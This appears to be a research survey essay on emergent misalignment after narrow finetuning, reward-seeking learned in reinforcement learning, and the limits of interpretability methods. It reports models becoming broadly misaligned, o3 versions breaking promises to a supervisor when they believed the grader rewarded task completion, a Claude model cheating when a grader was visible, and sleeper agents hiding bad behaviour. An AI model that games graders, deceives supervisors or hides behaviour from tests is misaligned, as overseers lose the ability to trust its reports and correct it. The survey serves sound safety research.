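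The two finetuned copies gave similar answers to each other, but often differed from the original model. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. The original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5, while the copies often rated theirs at 0.

One possible reason is that training on favourite teams taught both copies to express strong opinions, whereas the original model usually denies having any. Finetuning also made the copies less coherent. The southern copy sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1, and when Terry asked why, it once replied that the answer should have been 9. Training a third copy on favourite colours would help show whether sport contributed to these changes.

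### A persona that is already in the model

The most popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that finetuning activates a persona, a representation of what kind of person is speaking. Representing authors' traits helps a model predict their text, because someone who is reckless about medicine may also be reckless about money. Bad medical advice would then be evidence that the speaker is reckless, and the model would apply that trait to every subject. The security course would block this inference because it gives an innocent reason for the bad code.

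Nadaf looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful finetuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, differences between the activations reflected the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space that best captured these differences.

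The directions for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random directions would have an overlap of about 0.0008. Nadaf then removed the shared persona directions from the model's activations, or added them, and had another model judge the answers:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful finetuning only | 27.7% | – |
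| Directions removed throughout finetuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Directions added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | None |

Removing the directions only while the finetuned model was answering reduced misalignment by about a third, so they seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it.

When Nadaf removed the directions during finetuning, the broad behaviour dropped to zero, but the model also didn't learn to give the bad advice in its training data. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than separating the broad behaviour from the narrow one.

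Adding the directions doesn't have this problem. Nadaf found them by comparing reckless with cautious speakers, so it isn't surprising that adding them can make a model reckless, just as adding a steering vector can make it take risks. This shows that the original model already contained a way to become broadly misaligned, but not that finetuning on insecure code uses it.

### Is the breadth a by-product?

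A rival explanation is that the broad misalignment is a by-product of many tasks sharing the same weights. Gradient descent changes whatever weights make the harmful examples more likely, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. This explanation does not depend on any inference about the speaker.

Nadaf compared the two explanations by looking at the very first update of finetuning. For a set of questions unrelated to the training data, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer, Nadaf defined a margin:

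M = average of [log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)]

The effect of the first update on this margin is approximately:

R = ∇M · u

Here u is the direction in which the update moves the weights, and ∇M is the gradient of the margin. A positive R means the update makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.

In 69% of the question groups, R was higher for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material. But the average difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. After allowing for gradient size, ordinary harmless conversations pushed the margin up more than insecure code did. Most of the initial push was therefore unrelated to bad intent, as the by-product explanation would predict.

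Nadaf's finetuned models didn't reproduce the original control result either. After 375 updates, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The small difference in the first update didn't lead to the expected difference in behaviour, at least in this model.

In another test, Nadaf stopped the weights from changing along the persona directions. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This counts against a simple version of the by-product explanation, in which training changes the weights directly along those directions. But the weights could also produce the persona indirectly, and Nadaf reports that the misaligned models' weight changes barely overlapped with the directions in this test.

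Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. If bad examples are evidence about the speaker, the same amount of recklessness should be stronger evidence when it covers four subjects instead of one. The mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than merging four separately trained models did, and by 13.0 more than a mixture of harmless data did. However, the comparison with the merged model reversed when Nadaf used the full margin, which also counts aligned answers. Judged answers were also inconclusive, because the mixture wasn't reliably worse than single subjects.

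Nadaf concludes that the results favour the persona explanation, combined with a general drift. This conclusion seems too strong, because a by-product explanation also requires directions that already affect many behaviours before finetuning starts, so finding them doesn't count against it.

Experiments on documents about a model's specification give better evidence that prior associations matter. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two models were finetuned on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One model had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences as pro-American, and the other on documents that explained them as a matter of affordability. The first model became more pro-American on policy questions, while the second came to prefer accessible products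 in art and fashion. Because the finetuning examples were identical, they couldn't by themselves have determined how each model generalised.

### Why the narrow solution may be harder to reach

Neither explanation accounts for why training doesn't produce a model that gives bad advice on one subject and is otherwise unchanged. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task.

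A version of the earlier toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's score for a harmful answer, relative to a safe one, is:

score = −4 + b + m × x

Here x measures how medical the question is, from 0 to 1, while b and m are weights that start at zero. We train the model on harmful answers to purely medical questions, where x is 1. The gradient is then the same for b and m, so they rise together. If training stops when they add up to 6, each is 3. A narrow solution, with b = 0 and m = 6, would fit the training data equally well:

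| Question | Harmful before training | Harmful after gradient descent | Harmful under the narrow solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (x = 1) | 1.8% | 88% | 88% |
| Fitness (x = 0.5) | 1.8% | 62% | 27% |
| History (x = 0) | 1.8% | 27% | 1.8% |

Gradient descent finds a solution with a sum of squares of 18, compared with 36 for the narrow solution. This solution is easier to reach because changing the general weight b helps with every training example, and no example penalises the side effects. Adding safe answers to history questions would push b back down.

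In a real model, broad solutions might also be easier to reach if they took up more room in weight space. In singular learning theory, this extra room would appear as directions where the loss rises unusually slowly, such as w⁴ instead of w². Nadaf measured how a loss rose along weight directions linked to the persona and found that it rose as the ordinary w², with about seven times the curvature found along random directions. So if the broad solution is easier to reach, extra room along those directions probably isn't the reason.

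### Similarity to the training data

In the toy model, fitness questions are more affected than history questions because they are closer to the training data. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They collected 822 questions from a public chatbot site and measured how far each was from the finetuning data inside the original model:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity (question's activation, average activation of the training prompts)

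After finetuning, questions that were further away generally received less harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so the questions themselves don't explain the pattern.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance explains the answer to any one question. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer where it was strongest, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the advice datasets, but not the insecure code, closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more freedom to answer harmfully.

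The researchers tested this more directly by changing the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, they turned a question about exercise, supplements and blood donation into a programming task with fields for the same information. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the training data were formatted as code rather than as advice or conversation. The test questions were conversational, so the result fits the similarity explanation. It may also fit the persona explanation, because a wrong rule in a program could look more like a bug than like reckless advice to a patient.

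### Where the explanations conflict

The toy model shows how all four explanations could describe one process. The weight b acts like a persona that affects every subject. Training changes b as a by-product of fitting the medical examples, and the resulting solution is smaller than the narrow solution. The weight m makes the effect stronger on questions similar to those examples.

The explanations do conflict if the persona is a complete switch of character. A model that had simply become evil should be evil on every subject, however far that subject is from the training data. Li and colleagues compared their finetuned models with models prompted to be evil. On a wider set of questions, the average correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.75 for the finetuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. But the correlations for the prompted models ranged from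 −0.66 to +0.69, so their average doesn't show that prompts have a uniform effect.

Results also differ on whether different harmful datasets cause the same internal change. Nadaf compared models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction (similarity 0.90). Li and colleagues also found similar shifts for medical and financial advice (0.77), but almost no similarity between medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from an Olmo model trained on medical advice even raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

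Nadaf's three datasets all consisted of advice, and this shared format may partly explain why they led to the same change. That leaves little support for a single misalignment direction, although there could still be several personas, or one persona that takes different forms. A useful test would be to remove Nadaf's persona directions while finetuning on medical advice in code format. If misalignment still appeared, it would have to depend on something other than those directions.

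### When a model learns what the grader wants

Finetuning data contain the answers a model should give. In reinforcement learning, a grader only scores the model's own answers, so developers have even less control over what the model learns. The model can get high scores by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader rewards. Both strategies give the same results as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

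*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two with synthetic document finetuning, the method used to implant false claims. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, these preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

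The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each one broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader would reward. Its honest behaviour seems to have depended largely on the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

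A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had just become better at absorbing documents.

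Training a model to cheat had an even larger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average before this training and by 86 points after.

Not every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the experiment with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. This may be because Olmo 3 had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

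### Traits that spread along with reward

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the grader doesn't reward at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes between generations:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over the model's answers. ω is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The last term covers changes in the score of the same answer, and is zero for traits we can judge from the text alone, since the text doesn't change.

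Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint from another person. The grader rewards only correct answers, and an update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8:

| Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, correct | 30% | 36% |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 10% | 8% |
| Ignores the hint, correct | 20% | 24% |
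| Ignores the hint, wrong | 40% | 32% |

The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 40% to 44%, and the covariance is 0.04. Following hints becomes more common because it tends to occur in correct answers, even though the grader ignores it.

Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment like this on a Qwen model with half a billion weights, using four-option multiple-choice questions. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hints were right. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The changes they calculated from the covariance closely matched those they measured.

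This match is partly a check on the measurements, because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms. Researchers also can't calculate ω until they have the model's probabilities after the update. The equation can therefore describe how a trait spread, but predicting which traits will spread requires a further theory of what determines ω.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

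Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, aims to measure the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers tested their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, on several models and training pipelines. Variety in training may be one such pressure. A forum essay, *Physics of RL*, hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

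Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives an intuitive reason, which is that training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances. In a simplified example, a model can use either a trick that works in only one environment or a general strategy that works in all of them. Each update raises the score of the general strategy by 0.01, and also that of the local trick for the environment the update came from. The local tricks start 5 points ahead, and there are 1,000 updates in total:

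| Number of environments | Rise for each local trick | Rise for the general strategy | Final probability of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 98% |

Real training reinforces a strategy only when the model tries it, so a strategy that is very rare at first may take much longer to spread. In *Physics of RL*'s more detailed toy model, enough variety can still make up for a low starting probability. Neither model shows how rare reward-seeking is at the start of real training, or how often a real environment rewards a local trick equally well.

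Good behaviour can also spread from one subject to others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception and cheating.

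A strategy learned in training may spread only to situations of the same kind. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks. But on tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such things only when a grader was clearly visible and it had been told in the prompt that it would be graded.

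This differs from earlier work, cited by Højmark and colleagues, in which training on overt cheating made models behave worse on unrelated prompts. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Qi's model may have treated cheating as a legitimate way to pass training, much as the security course gave an innocent reason for insecure code. A simpler possible explanation is that cheating was rewarded only when a grader was present, so training reinforced it only in those situations. Researchers could test this by removing visible signs of grading from half the training environments and checking whether the cheating then spread to ordinary conversations.

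## What an internal explanation can establish and predict

Explanations of emergent misalignment often refer to something inside the model, such as a persona. Claims about a model's internals can mean four different things, which need different evidence:

1. A part of the model responds to something, such as text about recklessness.
2. That part causes a behaviour.
3. Nothing else in the model causes that behaviour.
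4. The explanation predicts what the model will do in new conditions.

An explanation can name what part of a network responds to, as with Cammarata's V-shape neuron. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" inside Claude changed its answer from 8 legs to 6, so that representation helps to cause the answer. The work on the modular addition network comes closest to showing that an explanation leaves out nothing important, because the network did better when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except its five frequencies from the output. No behaviour of a large language model has been explained as completely.

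Feng and colleagues used their account of two-hop questions to make a modest but correct prediction about which questions a model would answer less well when they froze its early or late layers during finetuning.

### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Barez and colleagues define three scores for how much a part contributes to a behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part / normal performance)

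sufficiency = performance with only the part / normal performance

specificity = effect on this behaviour / total effect on this and other behaviours

Suppose a model answers 80% of history questions correctly. It gets 20% right without a certain group of neurons, and 60% with only that group working. Necessity and sufficiency are then both 0.75. If removing the group also lowers accuracy by 30 points each in translation and arithmetic, specificity is 60/120, or 0.5.

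Backup mechanisms can distort these scores, as well as the results of other tests that disable part of a network. If either of two copies of a mechanism is enough to produce a behaviour, each copy has a necessity score of 0 but a sufficiency score of 1.

The result of a test also depends on whether it damages components or repairs them. Suppose one component works only if it gets correct inputs from two others. Damaging either input makes the answer wrong, so this test finds both. But if a researcher starts with both inputs damaged and repairs one, the answer stays wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that in circuits of this kind, damaging components one at a time identifies all of them, while repairing them one at a time identifies only the output.

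*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole components were largely the same for every task. Removing the shared components lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size, so they matter, but finding them reveals little about how the model does any one task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but they also varied between examples of the same task.

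### Eighty-five circuits for one task

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In this network, they found 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

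They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps. There are many ways to compute XOR. For example, an algorithm can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers tried two algorithms. Both fitted the network perfectly, and together they had 159 different mappings onto the neurons.

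Larger networks had more circuit-based explanations. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model handles far more inputs, which should rule out many candidate explanations, but it also has far more parts to build explanations from. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. In a network larger than the XOR one, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

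Circuits in language models also depend on how researchers look for them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits, partly because a component's effect differs so much between inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices that researchers could reasonably make, such as how to disable a component. The resulting circuits scored 0.27 for instability, so these choices did affect the result, but random circuits of the same size scored 0.42, which suggests that the methods find something real.

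A model may also use different computations for different examples of the same task. Standard methods for finding circuits can merge these computations into one circuit that doesn't describe any of them well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping examples with similar computations, then finding a circuit for each group.

Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. If two circuits predict the same behaviour and the same effects of interventions, either may be good enough. The choice matters when they predict different results for an input or an edit that nobody has tested.

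### When the mapping does the work

To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers can look for a mapping between its activations and the algorithm's variables. They then replace the activations that correspond to one variable with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This approach relies on a theory called causal abstraction.

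Suppose a model reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and predicts "Juana". A simple algorithm for this prediction needs one variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. If the model uses this algorithm, copying in the variable's value from a sentence where the first person named is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Their theorem has five assumptions:

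- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some activations can produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, a perfect mapping exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so the mapping can compute what the algorithm would output and select activations that make the network give the same output. The mapping itself then implements the algorithm, and the network may work quite differently.

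Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. A complex mapping made the algorithm fit almost perfectly even when the models' weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 updates, and linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only once that model was fully trained.

The complex mappings worked on new sentences but failed when the test used names that weren't in their training data. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can therefore catch some false explanations. The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but not that researchers could use limited data to learn one that works on new inputs.

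Most researchers use linear mappings, which the theorem doesn't cover. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although smaller networks do. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also mislead, by linking unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a subject's gender seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, which it never does in English.

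### Guarantees for replacement models

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders raise a different problem, because researchers interpret them in place of the original model and the two can differ. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove that their algorithm can give a correct upper limit, δ, on the difference between any number in the replacement's output and the corresponding number in the original's. The limit holds for a whole range of activations at one layer.

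For example, suppose part of a model computes max(0, x), its replacement computes 0.9 × max(0, x), and x can be anything from −1 to 2. The largest difference between their outputs is 0.2, when x = 2. A crude method might use only the ranges of the two outputs, 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.8, and so guarantee a difference of at most 2, which is correct but almost useless. Ladner and Althoff's method gives a tighter limit by tracking how both outputs depend on the same input, though this limit can still be well above the true difference.

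The proof assumes that the activations lie in a box, where each number can vary independently between two limits. Ladner and Althoff build each box from the activations for paraphrases of a sentence, one layer at a time. They can't yet combine these boxes into a guarantee for a whole model.

GPT-2 had a substantial gap at every layer, and the gap was larger in later layers. Retraining one sparse autoencoder lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 for every input in the range.

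They also attacked the replacements with paraphrases and compared the 20 most active features before and after. An overlap of 1 means that the two lists are identical, and 0.33 means that they share half their features:

| Replacement (average over layers) | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
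| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |

A change in features doesn't have to be the replacement's fault. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word changes.

The paper's main example is also less alarming than it looks, because there may be no actual sentence that produces the activations it relies on. The attack started by replacing "someone" with "somebody" in a request about culturing a sample. The researchers then searched the region around the paraphrases, and features related to biology disappeared at the activations they found.

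These results apply directly to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They are also a reason for caution about attribution graphs, although the proof doesn't yet cover the cross-layer transcoders used to build them. The results don't affect linear probes, activation patching or direct readings of neurons, because these methods don't use a replacement model.

### Partial explanations and long interactions

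Even careful explanations of small networks have turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of these networks in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both explanations had missed something.

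An incomplete search is a particular problem when researchers want to show that something is absent. If they find no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation, one could still exist in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting exactly what the search covered instead of claiming that no such circuit exists.

Agents, which take many actions in a row, are even harder to explain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of possible actions, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose weren't on the list. When asked to find a Tesla on a car-sales site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't there.

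A linear probe predicted these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would score an invented action above a valid one 80% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction fixed 85% of the invented actions but broke 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for the whole dataset, steering would fix about 574 actions and break about 98.

This is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but it doesn't explain the error. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the steering effect. When Aghzal and colleagues tried strengthening attention heads and weakening MLPs, their best combination corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Pretrained sparse autoencoders revealed no interpretable features behind the errors.

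Activation patching works best with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "key" and "keys", but an agent's good and bad decisions come from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen, but this made the agent invent an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs then diverged. The location of the relevant information also varied, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same value before and could copy it from its history instead of the list.

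### Predicting what finetuning will do

A prediction is most useful if researchers can make it before they train or release a model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. The survey tested the experts' general expectations, so it doesn't show whether researchers could have predicted the misalignment from measurements inside the model.

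Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a warning in Qwen models with 32 billion weights. They recorded the activations for test questions before finetuning, and used a statistical model to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares its typical error with that of simply guessing the average score:

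| Finetuning data | Test questions | Variation explained (R²) | Error when guessing the average | Error using activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | General | 0.44 | 26.5 | 19.7 |
| Risky financial advice | Harmful | 0.52 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Insecure code | Harmful | 0.22 | 24.0 | 20.8 |

These results use activations averaged across each prompt in the instruction-tuned model. Across all versions of the test, the activations explained 22–52% of the variation between questions.

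However, the statistical model was fitted to the scores that other questions received after finetuning, so someone would have to finetune the language model and grade some of its answers before predicting the remaining scores. The method can show which questions are likely to get harmful answers, but it couldn't have predicted emergent misalignment before anyone had seen it. It also doesn't identify a mechanism, because it measures activations along 150 random directions, and those measurements may mostly reflect each question's subject.

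Another result suggests why finetuning affects some questions more than others. The more a test prompt's activations resembled those of the training prompts before finetuning, the more similarly finetuning tended to change both. In a middle layer, this initial resemblance explained 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that misalignment is worse on questions closer to the training data.

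These results all come from three combinations of model and dataset. The models belong to one family and were finetuned with low-rank adapters. Other researchers could repeat the method on a new model, but they would have to refit the predictor.

Persona vectors come closer to providing a forecast. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy in two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Before finetuning, they measured how much further a dataset's answers lay along a trait's direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts. This helped them predict which data would strengthen the trait. After finetuning, the model's shift along a trait's direction correlated with how strongly it showed the trait, with correlations of 0.76–0.97.

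The high correlations come from models that had already changed, so they don't measure the accuracy of the screening. A new model also needs its own vectors, though the same procedure can find them. Someone also has to choose the trait in advance. Before researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they had little reason to check whether training on insecure code would make a model evil.

Circuits may also help to predict generalisation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2025 study by Sun, which found that models using the same circuit for different versions of a task generalised better to longer inputs and new combinations. Researchers could measure this consistency and use it to predict generalisation without fully understanding the circuit.

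Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether an explanation helps people by asking them to predict a model's behaviour with and without it. For example, if they are right 70% of the time with the explanation and 55% without it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Such studies are expensive, but they could identify explanations that sound convincing but don't improve people's predictions.

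### How much understanding is enough?

Some researchers aim to reverse-engineer models completely. A complete explanation would be most valuable for showing that a model has no hidden mechanism for deception, which a partial explanation can't do. The modular addition network shows that a nearly complete explanation is possible for a small task, and Cammarata's work on neurons gives some reason to think that larger models are easier to understand than they seemed. But the repeated revisions to the group-operation explanations show how hard it is to know when an explanation is complete. Compute is another obstacle, since training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours.

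Others, including Nanda, think partial understanding is enough for many practical purposes. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide bad behaviour during ordinary tests, and have detected that behaviour from the models' activations without a full account of the models. But such a detector can stop working on unfamiliar inputs without any obvious sign of failure.

A third view is that full understanding is the wrong goal. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a network trained on a complicated task has a compact description. Barez and colleagues report the argument that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful systems, and that money spent on behavioural safeguards might reduce risk more. This is a strong argument against requiring full understanding before every release, but a weaker one against looking inside models, because behavioural tests can miss failures that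 appear only in untested situations.

The practical approach has the best evidence so far. Probes and steering can already help with specific problems that researchers know how to measure. But these successes don't show that a model is free of problems nobody has looked for.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target between these positions. He wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which would not require a complete account of every computation. With 2027 weeks away, researchers have not reached this target. Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey reports that current methods still leave many behaviours unexplained, often work less well on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models.
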